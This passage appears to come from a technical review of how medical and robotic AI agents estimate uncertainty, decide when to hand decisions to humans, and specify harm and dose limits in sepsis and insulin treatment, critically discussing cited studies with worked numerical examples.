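Festor and colleagues checked the estimates in two small grid worlds. In a 7 × 7 grid without chance events, they stored moves from the central square with a probability of 1%, so the agent had little experience of it. The epistemic estimate was high there, and the aleatoric estimate was small everywhere.

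The other grid, 2 × 6, had a cliff between the start and the goal, and a wind that pushed the agent towards the cliff with a probability of 20% whatever the agent did. The aleatoric estimate was highest where the wind had most effect on the outcome, and it decreased as the agent neared the goal. This was as expected, because an agent with three windy steps left has a 49% chance of falling, compared with 20% for an agent with one. The epistemic estimate was higher at the far end of the grid, because the agent kept falling off before reaching it and so had learned less about it.

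The medical test used a model of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, adapted from earlier work on intensive-care records. The model has 752 patient states and 25 actions. Every four hours, the agent chooses doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Epistemic uncertainty fell as visits to a state rose, and was high only in the less visited states. Festor and colleagues suggest showing clinicians both uncertainty estimates, so that they can give a recommendation little weight when epistemic uncertainty is high and watch the patient closely when aleatoric uncertainty is high.

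This proof of concept shows that the epistemic estimate behaves sensibly, but a plain count of visits would also identify rarely visited states. The paper is also inconsistent about which visits it counts, since the text refers to visits in the hospital data and a figure caption refers to simulated runs of the learned policy. A state that the policy visits often in simulation may still be rare in the hospital data.

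Festor and colleagues did not test whether uncertain recommendations were more often wrong, whether a clinician would have done better in those cases, or at what level of uncertainty the agent should hand over. They only sketched the display and did not try it with clinicians. They also acknowledge that real patients' conditions vary continuously and are more complex than the model. Sorting every patient into one of 752 states could hide the cases that matter most for handing over, since a patient with an unusual disease may be grouped with ordinary patients and get a low uncertainty score.

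### Telling ignorance from chance in practice

Researchers dispute whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated outside such small examples. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which an ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates were almost perfectly correlated. It also cites evidence that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and concludes that an exact split is impossible.

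*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports on a model designed to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The model's epistemic estimate tracked its errors. Its aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. It tracked disagreement between human labellers, but only when the training data included labels from several people, which many medical and robotic datasets lack.

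A correlation between the two estimates isn't necessarily a fault, because the true quantities may also be correlated. A rare disease, for example, may be both poorly documented and unpredictable. To find out how much correlation is excessive, Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known processes, so that they could calculate the true uncertainty. They tested 17 methods on 312 variants of the task. The true aleatoric uncertainty and the true spread of plausible answers had an average rank correlation of 0.42 (1 would mean identical rankings). The two estimates from a standard ensemble had a correlation of 0.36, which is not excessive by this measure. One method based on decision trees gave estimates with a correlation of 1.00, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty was useless there.

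Accuracy was a bigger problem. The methods' epistemic estimates had rank correlations with the truth of 0.16 to 0.69, and their aleatoric estimates had correlations of 0.42 to 0.86. Most methods measured the spread of plausible answers better than they measured the full expected error, which also includes the model's bias.

The best method also depended on how the case was unfamiliar. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. They scored each method by the chance that a random red wine gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a random white one, so guessing scores 0.5. Two distance-aware methods, SNGP-Het and VLGP, scored 0.98, and an ensemble scored 0.97. But when the red and white wines were equally far from the training data and differed only in how their features combined, the ensemble led with 0.67, and the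 distance-aware methods fell to 0.55 and 0.53.

A patient can be unfamiliar because their blood pressure is far outside the recorded range, or because their readings are individually ordinary but rarely occur together. The tests covered only numerical predictions from tables of data, so they provide little evidence about camera images. They suggest that a designer should try a detector on several kinds of unfamiliar case before relying on it.

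### Deciding when to hand over

An agent that estimates its uncertainty to be high can widen its safety margins or gather more information before it acts. A delivery robot, for example, can slow down and leave a larger gap. The agent can also abstain (make no recommendation) or defer (hand the decision to a person or a simpler fallback controller).

A basic rule is to defer when the expected harm of acting exceeds the expected harm of deferring:

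p_agent × L > d + p_human × L.

Here p_agent and p_human are the chances that the agent and the person make a serious error, L is the harm of such an error, and d is the harm caused by the delay. A designer can add the cost of the person's time to d.

Suppose a serious dosing error causes 100 units of harm. The agent can hand over to a physician, who takes half an hour to respond and makes such an error in 2% of cases. The wait causes 1.5 units of harm to a stable patient and 12 to a rapidly deteriorating one. The agent can also follow a standard protocol at once, which leads to a serious error in 6% of cases. The agent's own error rate is 1% for familiar patients and 10% for unfamiliar ones.

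| Patient | Agent acts | Physician decides | Protocol | Lowest expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, stable | 1 | 3.5 | 6 | agent acts |
| Unfamiliar, stable | 10 | 3.5 | 6 | physician |
| Unfamiliar, deteriorating | 10 | 14 | 6 | protocol |

The agent is equally uncertain about both unfamiliar patients, but the best response to each is different. If the agent deferred whenever its uncertainty passed a fixed threshold, it would call the physician for both.

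The comparison also has to use the physician's error rate for patients like the one in question. If the physician finds the unfamiliar stable patient difficult too and makes serious errors in 9% of such cases, calling the physician has an expected loss of 10.5 units, which is slightly worse than letting the agent act.

A cautious designer might compare CVaRs instead of averages, but would need to use CVaR for both the agent and the physician. At α = 0.05, the CVaR is 20 units for the agent with the familiar patient and 41.5 for the physician. An agent that compared its CVaR of 20 with the physician's average of 3.5 would defer, although it does better than the physician on both measures.

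The rule as written uses only the average chance of error, so disagreement within an ensemble doesn't affect it. For the unfamiliar patient, the agent's 10% could mean that all ten networks predict a 10% chance of error, or that five predict 0% and five predict 20%. In both cases, acting has an expected loss of 10 units and the protocol has a loss of 6, so the protocol is better. But if a blood test could show which five networks are right, the agent could act when the chance is 0% and follow the protocol when it is 20%, reducing the average loss to 3 units. The test is worth doing if its delay and discomfort add less than 3 units. If all ten networks correctly predict 10%, the test can't improve the decision. The practical reason for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is to decide whether such a test is worth doing.

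An agent that makes a series of decisions must also choose when to defer. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) point out that earlier methods treated each decision separately and ignored its long-term effects. Their method compares deferring now with waiting until the next step. Waiting may make deferral unnecessary if the patient is stable and a laboratory result is due in an hour, but the agent should defer before giving the next dose if that dose could commit the patient to a dangerous course.

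An agent can also learn when to defer if deferring is one of the actions it can choose. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) does this for antibiotic prescriptions, with an adjustable bonus for deferring to the doctor. As the share of deferred cases rose from 45% to 85%, the algorithm's advantage over doctors grew in the cases it decided itself. Its reduction in ineffective treatment rose from 2.0% to 3.1%, and its reduction in the use of second-line antibiotics rose from 20% to 29%.

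These figures cover only the cases the algorithm decided. If they are percentage points, the algorithm prevented about 1.1 ineffective treatments per 100 patients overall when it decided 55% of cases, and about 0.5 when it decided 15%. An agent that defers more cases can look better while helping fewer people. Judging it fairly requires counting the harm to all patients, including those it hands over.

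### When stopping is not safe

Many safety systems rely on the machine being able to stop when its uncertainty is high. A robot arm sorting objects on a table can usually stop, leaving the task unfinished. But a drone has to land somewhere, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. In surgery, an instrument may be inside the patient when the robot hands over control.

Doing nothing while a patient waits for a physician is also a treatment decision. In the example above, the physician's decision is 8 units better than the agent's for an unfamiliar patient, so handing over is worthwhile only if the delay causes less than 8 units of harm. If harm grows steadily with time, the stable patient can wait up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, but the deteriorating one only 20 minutes. An agent without an estimate of how long help will take can't apply the deferral rule properly.

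The designer therefore has to specify what the agent does between the request and the answer. The agent could follow the protocol for the deteriorating patient while the physician is on the way, and the physician could adjust the treatment on arrival. This combination may be better than any single option in the table. But a fallback needs testing in the situations that trigger it. A protocol that works for ordinary patients may fail for those unfamiliar to the agent, and keeping the last dose unchanged is dangerous if that dose caused the deterioration.

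### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction can set the threshold for asking for help without trusting the model's own confidence. It uses examples with known answers to decide how many options the model must keep open to include the right one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that plan with a language model.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists up to four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. The designer has already collected 400 similar scenarios with known correct answers and scored each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st-lowest score, because 0.85 × 401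 rounds up to 341.

If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, it keeps both, so it asks. With 0.8 and 0.1, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead.

The guarantee holds if the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, because its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 401 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is therefore 341/401, or just over 85%, and in those cases the robot keeps the correct option. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the lowest probability that the model assigns to a correct answer at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

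The argument holds however poor the model's probabilities are, but a poor model makes the robot ask for help more often. In the kitchen tests, the robot asked in 67% of trials with Google's PaLM 2. In a test without the robot, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 would have asked in 86%. Both models chose a correct plan 87% of the time.

With PaLM 2, however, the robot completed the task in only 76% of trials. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also weights all failures equally, so putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as misplacing an apple.

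Later work has tried to account for the robot's physical abilities. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot predicts the outcomes of several possible movements and compares them with the instruction. If one outcome fits, the robot acts. If several remain plausible, it asks a question. If none fits, it asks a person to take control. In a cup-moving task, people had to intervene in 6% of steps, compared with 16% when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the request. In a harder insertion task, the rates were 5% and 26%.

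The ensemble asked more often partly because disagreement about movements doesn't always matter. There are many good ways to grasp a cup, for example. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Yuan and colleagues count a spoken question as a single step of intervention. Still, the comparison suggests that a robot should ask when it is unsure of the outcome rather than of the exact movement.

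Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a trained predictor to estimate how far each proposed movement is from what an expert would do. The robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold, which they set by running whole simulated tasks and counting failures. The robot met its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and missed it by about one percentage point in the other. The targets were only 35% to 80%, though, so even a robot that met the highest could fail one task in five.

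For one robot model, Liu and colleagues also compared different triggers:

| Trigger for asking | Average task success | Share of steps with help |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 62.8% | 0% |
| Random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Visual distance from stored examples | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| Entropy of the proposed action | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Trained predictor | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Asking at random in half of all steps added less than 3 points, so most of the benefit depends on asking at the right time. Visual distance was the weakest of the three informed triggers, which fits the finding about wines that a case can be difficult without being far from the data.

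Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, also found an advantage for trained triggers. They trained theirs on an expert's step-by-step labels of when a robot needed help. In runs that ended in failure, it triggered help requests in 47% of steps, compared with 12% for a conformal threshold on entropy. In successful runs, the rates were 5% and 3%. The labels take time to collect and, as Karli and colleagues acknowledge, depend partly on the annotator's judgement.

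The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and new cases are equally likely to occur in any order. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, call this condition difficult to verify and often violated. For robots, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that successive readings are correlated, hardware wears and sensors drift, so the guarantees do not strictly hold in use.

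A change in the mix of patients alone can break the guarantee. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients have a common disease and 10% a rare one, and the method includes the correct diagnosis for 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its overall coverage is 85%, as guaranteed. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the rare disease, coverage falls to 65%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this kind of failure on medical images and recommends reweighting the calibration cases if the new mix is known.

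Other remedies need less advance knowledge. Correia and Louizos use new cases without known answers to estimate how much coverage is lost. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds deliberately altered runs to a robot's training and calibration data, which can improve failure detection when conditions change. Neither method is guaranteed to work for every kind of change. Conformal prediction controls how often a robot fails on cases like those already collected, so it can't replace a test of whether a case is new.

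### The people who take over

A request for help works only if someone pays attention to it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are seriously wrong. A detector flags 9 of the 10, along with 5% of the sound decisions. That makes about 59 alarms, of which only 15% are real. If busy staff dismiss a third of the alarms unread, they catch 6 of the 10 errors.

A more sensitive detector might flag all 10 errors and 20% of the sound decisions, for a total of 208 alarms. If the extra false alarms lead staff to dismiss half of all alarms, an effect known as alarm fatigue, they catch only 5 of the errors.

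*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models part of this problem for a machine that advises a person. The model includes the probability that the person follows each piece of advice, and it subtracts a fixed penalty β each time the machine gives any. Under the best policy, the machine gives advice only when doing so, and continuing to advise well afterwards, gains at least β over giving no more advice for the rest of the task. It gives none when the person is already doing well or is unlikely to follow it. But the model assumes that people's willingness to follow a given piece of advice stays the same however often the machine advises them, so it can't represent alarm fatigue.

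Overreliance is the opposite problem. In the first example, the detector raises no alarm for 941 decisions, one of which is seriously wrong. A physician who reviews them all will almost never find a serious error, and may come to treat the lack of an alarm as proof that a decision is sound. If the agent then encounters a kind of patient that all its networks misjudge in the same way, errors will increase without any alarm, and physicians may no longer be checking.

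A robot that asks for help can create a lot of work for the person who answers. In a sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, Ren and colleagues' robot asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers accurately, and in Liu and colleagues' simulations the "expert" is another trained policy, which cannot tire. Neither experiment could therefore reveal alarm fatigue or overreliance. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials, so if the person answered one request in ten wrongly, the share of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 80%, below the promised 85%.

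## Specifying risk for medical treatment

A risk measure, a level α and a training method are of little use until someone defines harm for the agent. The designer of a treatment agent has to decide which harms to count, how far ahead to look for them, how to weigh them against each other, and which doses the agent may never give. In the examples so far, the penalty for a severe reaction was 100 units. With a real drug, someone has to choose that number, and many of the problems with treatment agents come from such choices rather than from the learning algorithm.

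Researchers have studied sepsis more than any other case. Doctors give septic patients fluids and vasopressors to keep blood flowing to the organs. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and high doses of vasopressors can cut off circulation to the fingers or gut.

### Survival as the only goal

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, an agent that learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors. Its reward depended on whether the patient survived. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, call it a landmark and follow much of its design in their experiments. They divide the doses of each drug into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. The agent receives 100 points if the patient is alive at discharge or at the end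 of the record, and 0 otherwise. Each record covers at most 80 hours, from 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after.

Survival is a sensible starting point for the reward because everyone agrees it matters, and a designer who counts nothing else doesn't have to decide how to weigh kidney damage against death. But a patient who leaves intensive care needing dialysis for life then earns the same 100 points as one who recovers fully, and a patient who dies the day after the record ends can count as a survivor.

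The discount factor γ also affects the horizon. Sun and Tang train with γ = 0.99 per step. If the agent acts every four hours, 80 hours is 20 steps, and survival at the end is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰, or about 82 points, at the start. If it acts every hour, 80 hours is 80 steps, and the same survival is worth about 45 points. Shortening the steps without adjusting γ therefore gives later outcomes less weight, even if the designer didn't intend it.

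*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from rewards based only on death. Recent agents often use the SOFA score, which adds up the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. The agent then gets feedback at every step, and kidney damage affects the reward even if the patient survives.

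The formula still matters because it determines how much each improvement counts. Yan and colleagues set the reward at each step to 1/SOFA, so reducing a patient's score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while reducing it from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.008. The agent gains about 66 times as much from the first improvement, although the second patient is in far more danger. Using −SOFA would make every point count equally, and −SOFA² would make points count more at higher scores. The last is probably the best choice for a risk-averse agent, since applying CVaR to 1/SOFA would give the agent very little incentive to stop a critically ill patient from getting worse.

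### Four-hour steps

The AI Clinician grouped each patient's records into four-hour blocks, as did nearly all the sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list. Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that blocks this long can miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. Schulam and Saria had already argued on theoretical grounds that grouping data this way biases what an agent learns, and Lu and colleagues later found that one-hour steps led to a significantly different policy. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers within a block, the agent may receive only an average that looks normal. The length of a step affects which harms the agent can detect and how quickly it can respond.

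Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. For a fair comparison, they converted each policy's doses so that they could test it on data with any of the four step lengths. On hourly data, they estimated that 96.3% of patients would survive under the two-hour policy and 93.3% under the eight-hour policy, compared with 94.1% under the clinicians. The four-hour policy had the highest estimate, 97.6%, but this was based on the equivalent of only 26 patients because few patients in the records had received treatment similar to what the policy recommended.

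The one-hour and two-hour policies were the most stable overall in one version of the algorithm, but no step length was consistently best in the other. Even the two-hour estimate rested on the equivalent of about 47 patients out of roughly 2,750 in the test set, and its margin of error overlapped with that of the eight-hour policy. The study also excluded stays shorter than eight hours, which may have removed some of the patients who died fastest. The results give designers reason to question the four-hour convention, but not enough evidence to choose a replacement.

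### Treatments that lead to dead ends

An agent can also look for the point at which treatment can no longer help. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, and a rescue state as one from which recovery is certain with the right treatment. Hospital records show when a patient died or recovered, but not when the patient entered either kind of state, which may have been much earlier.

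Their method therefore estimates separate values for death and recovery. The value for death assigns a penalty of 1 to death and 0 to everything else. Without discounting, the lowest expected penalty after giving treatment a in state s is the patient's chance of dying under the best possible later care, D(s, a). The value for recovery assigns a reward of 1 to recovery and 0 to everything else, so the highest expected reward is the best achievable chance of recovery, R(s, a). In a dead-end, D is 1 and R is 0 for every treatment.

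If every patient eventually dies or recovers, R equals 1 − D, so perfect estimates would make one of them redundant. With limited data the two estimates can disagree, so the second is a useful check on the first. Fatemi and colleagues train one network to discover dead-ends, another to confirm them, and a third to summarise the patient's condition.

The death value also limits how often a policy may choose each treatment:

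π(a|s) ≤ 1 − D(s, a).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives treatment a in state s. Suppose a dose has a 30% chance of leading to a dead-end. Patients in a dead-end always die, so D must be at least 0.3, and the policy may give the dose with a probability of at most 0.7. If the dose always leads to a dead-end, D is 1 and the policy may never give it.

This rule is weak when there is a safe alternative. It would allow a policy to give the dose to 70% of similar patients even if another treatment carried no risk. For very sick patients, the rule can be impossible to satisfy. If the only two options, one of which may be to do nothing, each have a D of 0.6, the policy may choose each with a probability of at most 0.4, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The death value is therefore more useful for warning a clinician about a treatment than for choosing one.

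The CVaR version, in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), learns the whole distribution of outcomes and replaces D with its CVaR. Since death costs 1 and survival costs 0, a chance of death p has a CVaR of p/α, up to a maximum of 1. The limits then depend heavily on α:

| Chance of death after the treatment | Limit at α = 1 | Limit at α = 0.1 | Limit at α = 0.05 |
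|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 80% | 60% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

At α = 0.05, the rule forbids any treatment that leaves the patient with at least a 5% chance of dying. In Sun and Tang's data, 5.9% of patients died. If the best available care for a patient left a 5.9% risk of death, the rule would forbid every option. A level that seems reasonable for a rare drug reaction can be useless in intensive care, where a substantial risk of death is normal.

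The method recommends avoiding a treatment if its CVaR values for both death and recovery are beyond set thresholds. With perfect estimates and the same thresholds, this flags every treatment that a rule based on averages would flag, and usually more. A smaller α can therefore give earlier warnings, but also more false alarms.

Fatemi and colleagues report that dead-ends exist in real records of septic patients, and that clinicians sometimes gave treatments other than the ones their method considered secure. The first finding is hard to confirm, because records can't show that an untried treatment would have failed. Suppose doctors usually withdraw life support from patients with a certain pattern of organ failure. Nearly all of them will die, and a network may learn that the pattern is a dead-end even if some could have lived. If doctors then relied on the network's warnings to decide when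 to stop treatment, the resulting deaths would make those warnings look correct in later records.

### Blood glucose

In blood glucose control, a patient's blood sugar can be dangerously high or dangerously low. Too much insulin can lower it enough to cause a seizure or death within hours, while moderately high blood sugar usually does damage more slowly. A penalty based only on distance from the target would be the same for both at equal distances.

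Kovatchev and colleagues published a rescaling of blood glucose in 1997 that addresses this. For a reading G in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the rescaled value is

f(G) = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381],

and the usual risk score is 10·f(G)². The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | f(G) | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.50 | 22.5 |
| 70 | −0.88 | 7.8 |
| 112 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
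| 180 | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 1.50 | 22.4 |

A reading of 50 mg/dL scores 22.5, while a reading of 180 scores only 7.7, even though 180 is slightly farther from the zero point (68 mg/dL above it, compared with 62 below). The two ends of the normal target range, 70 and 180, have almost the same score, and a reading has to reach about 250 to score as high as a reading of 50. If an agent adds up the scores over time, it treats one hour at 50 as roughly equal to three hours at 180. A clinician can examine that ratio and object to it, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

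A reward based on the score can put less weight on danger than the score itself does. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) uses a version of the score with a different multiplier, which equals 5.1 at the ends of the target range. It subtracts the score from 5.1, so that readings within the range earn a positive reward, and then multiplies the positive rewards by 10. A reading of 112 therefore earns 51 points, a reading of 70 earns about 0, and a dangerous reading of 40 loses only 19.

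Suppose an agent can hold a patient's blood sugar at 70, or take a gamble with equal chances of 112 and 40. With the multiplied rewards, the gamble averages 16 points and the steady option 0, so the agent gambles. With the original score, it would stay at 70. Frost and colleagues add a penalty of 10,000 points when blood sugar falls below 10 or rises above 600, which discourages the most extreme outcomes but doesn't affect this choice. An agent trained on CVaR would be less inclined to gamble, but it would be simpler to leave the rewards unmultiplied.

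*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026), a dataset of insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive-care patients, uses a similar reward. As printed, its formula gives a negative reward below about 77 and above about 165 mg/dL, so the range without a penalty is narrower than 70 to 180. The difference comes from a single constant, and agents trained on the two versions would aim for different ranges.

### When averages hide harm

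Averaging readings before scoring them can also hide dangerous swings. If a patient's blood sugar is 50 for half of a four-hour block and 250 for the other half, the average is 150, which has a risk score of 2.9. Scoring the two readings first and then averaging the scores gives about 22.5.

Frost and colleagues looked for such distortions in the records of 12,238 patients on insulin infusions. Grouping the data into time blocks hid many episodes of low and high sugar, and it often reversed cause and effect. For example, a nurse might measure high sugar at 10:10 and raise the insulin rate at 10:24. To avoid using information from the future, researchers usually pair the treatment in each block with the readings from the block before. The higher dose then appears to follow the normal readings from before 10:00, and the high sugar appears to be its result. Even with one-hour blocks, this reversal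 affected over 70% of the measurements that prompted a change in insulin within the same block.

Frost and colleagues then tested the effect on agents, using a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. To produce training records, another agent, standing in for a competent clinician, treated virtual patients at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. The researchers trained three algorithms on these records, either unprocessed or resampled, and had them treat six virtual patients who were not in the records.

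Every agent trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician, and some scored up to 60% below agents trained on the unprocessed records. When trained on unprocessed records, the two algorithms designed to improve on the recorded decisions clearly did so. Splitting the records into regular 10-minute decisions was less harmful than using longer blocks, but agents trained this way acted as if they could correct a dose after 10 minutes, when they might have to wait two hours.

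Evaluation on the same grouped records did not reveal the problem and overestimated the performance of agents trained on blocks by a factor of 1.5 to 3. This is a reason to be careful with Sun and Tang's estimates, because they had no simulator to check the estimates against and used grouped data even for their one-hour policies.

The simulation may exaggerate the damage, because it described patients by only a few measurements and spaced decisions at random, whereas real clinicians check unstable patients more often. Still, 43 of the 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed resampled their data, so the problem could affect much of the field. An agent can use the original timings if it discounts by elapsed time instead of by the number of steps, as Frost and Harris do in some of their tests with a factor of 0.999 per minute. At that rate, harm a day from now counts for about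 24% of the same harm now, however many decisions come in between.

### Doses nobody has tried

Agents that recommend sepsis treatments or insulin doses usually learn offline, from past patient records, because experimenting on patients would be too dangerous. With few patients on each rare dose, some rare doses look better in the records than they are. Suppose the records include 1,000 patients on the usual dose, 90% of whom survived, and two patients on each of ten unusual doses, whose true survival rate is 70%. The chance that both patients survive is 49% for any given unusual dose, but 99.9% for at least one of the ten. An agent that picks the dose with the highest recorded survival rate will therefore almost certainly recommend an unusual dose.

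An offline agent learns only from existing treatment records, so if it overestimates the value of a dose, it cannot correct the error by trying the dose. Training can make the error worse, because the agent values each earlier decision by assuming that it will later choose the dose with the highest estimated value. Designers therefore make offline agents pessimistic about doses with little support in the records.

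One way is to forbid those doses. Sun and Tang's algorithm estimates how likely clinicians were to give each dose in the patient's state and excludes any whose probability is below a threshold. Another is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty during training:

κ × (average predicted value of the doses the agent might choose − average predicted value of the recorded doses).

The weight κ sets the degree of pessimism. To reduce the penalty, the network has to lower its predictions for doses that are not in the records, unless the data support higher ones. CVaR can't replace this pessimism because it doesn't reflect how little data the agent has. The CVaR version of dead-end discovery uses CVaR to account for chance and CQL to account for treatments missing from the data.

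A pessimistic agent avoids doses that doctors rarely give, whether those doses are rare because they are dangerous or because doctors have not yet learned that they work. The more pessimistic the agent is, the more it copies the clinicians it was meant to improve on.

Yan and colleagues argue that CQL also fails to stop a series of familiar doses from leading to an unfamiliar condition. Each litre of fluid may be ordinary for a patient with sepsis, but ten litres may leave them in a condition that no patient in the records reached, where the agent's predictions are guesses. Their method adds a "guardian", a classifier that detects combinations of patient state and dose unlike those in the records. During training, the agent has to keep the expected number of these combinations below a limit, with later ones counting for less.

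A second set of limits covers the patient's condition. Oxygen saturation should stay at or above 92%, and urine output at or above 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour. These limits protect against harms that the reward might not capture, and they stop the agent from copying recorded treatments that were unsafe. But they cap only expected totals, so a few patients could still spend a long time short of oxygen.

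Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis. Their best agent had an estimated mortality of 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under standard care, a reduction of 78%. The figure comes from records and not from a trial, and other results in the paper suggest treating it with caution:

| Agent | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0.79 | 4.9% |
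| CQL with guardian | 0.91 | 5.5% |
| Model-based agent with guardian, no limits on condition | 0.57 | 2.3% |
| Model-based agent with guardian and limits | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Standard care | – | 6.3% |

The agents with the lowest estimated mortality agreed least with clinicians, so the records contain the least evidence about them. Adding the guardian to CQL raised both agreement and estimated mortality, so part of CQL's apparent advantage may have come from its overly optimistic estimates in unfamiliar states. The clearest evidence for the guardian comes from the model-based agents without it. They hardly ever agreed with clinicians and departed so far from the records that the paper gives no mortality estimate for them.

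### Dose limits and abstention

A designer can also set hard limits on doses. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, combine such limits with CQL in an agent for burn patients aged 65 and over. The agent adjusts propofol, an anaesthetic that can lower blood pressure, and recommends a dose of ketamine alongside it. Its reward at each step is

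The reward function adds 2.0 if mean arterial pressure is between 65 and 90 mmHg. It subtracts 0.01 times the predicted IL-6 over the next 6 hours, 0.005 times the propofol rate, and 0.02 times any ketamine above 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

The second term uses the area under the predicted curve of IL-6, a marker of inflammation. The formula makes the trade-offs easy to check. If the area is in picogram-hours per millilitre, lowering average IL-6 by 33 picograms per millilitre for six hours counts as much as keeping the patient's blood pressure in range. That seems to give IL-6 too much weight, since Yuan and colleagues say nobody has yet established whether suppressing inflammation during surgery helps these patients.

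The first term also doesn't account for severity. A blood pressure of 64 receives the same 2-point penalty as one of 40, although 40 is an emergency. A risk-averse agent trained on this reward would guard against long periods of low pressure, but it would treat slightly low and dangerously low pressure the same. A graded penalty, like the one for glucose, would solve this.

The agent may not give more than 100 micrograms of propofol or 20 of ketamine per kilogram per minute. It may not change the propofol rate by more than 20, or the ketamine rate by more than 5, within any five minutes. If it proposes a dose outside these limits, the program moves the dose to the nearest permitted value. The agent therefore never violated the limits, while a version without this step violated them 4.2% of the time. This shows that the program works, but a permitted dose can still be wrong for a frail patient.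 The study classed 2.1% of this agent's actions as unsafe.

Before recommending a dose, the agent also calculates a confidence score out of 5 from the width of its forecast, the number of recent measurements, and the disagreement within an ensemble. It withholds the recommendation if the score is below 2.5, which happened 7.3% of the time. It then tells the clinician which data are missing, such as an IL-6 result from the last 12 hours, and suggests a test. This is more useful than a refusal alone because it gives the clinician a way to reduce the uncertainty.

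Yuan and colleagues estimate that the agent would increase the time in the target pressure range from 62% to 72% and reduce the share of patients who need vasopressors from 27% to 18%. They got these figures by running the agent in a model learned from records, so any error the model shares with the agent's training could make the results look better than they are. The study had only 614 episodes, 55 of them in patients aged 85 or over.

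Limits can also depend on the patient's condition. *SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) is a proposed design for software that delivers therapy. The program first removes every action that medical experts have forbidden in the current situation, such as intense exercise for an exhausted patient, and then compares the predicted benefits of the rest. A forbidden action stays forbidden however large its expected benefit, whereas an agent whose reward merely includes a penalty for harm will accept the harm if the expected benefit is large enough. If a patient reports suicidal thoughts, the program's only permitted action is to alert a person. Rim has tested the design only on simulated patients.

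### Harm in written advice

A language model that advises clinicians can recommend almost anything, so a designer has no fixed list of doses to limit. The model can also leave out something the patient needs. The NOHARM benchmark for clinical language models therefore grades the severity of potential harm and counts omissions as harms.

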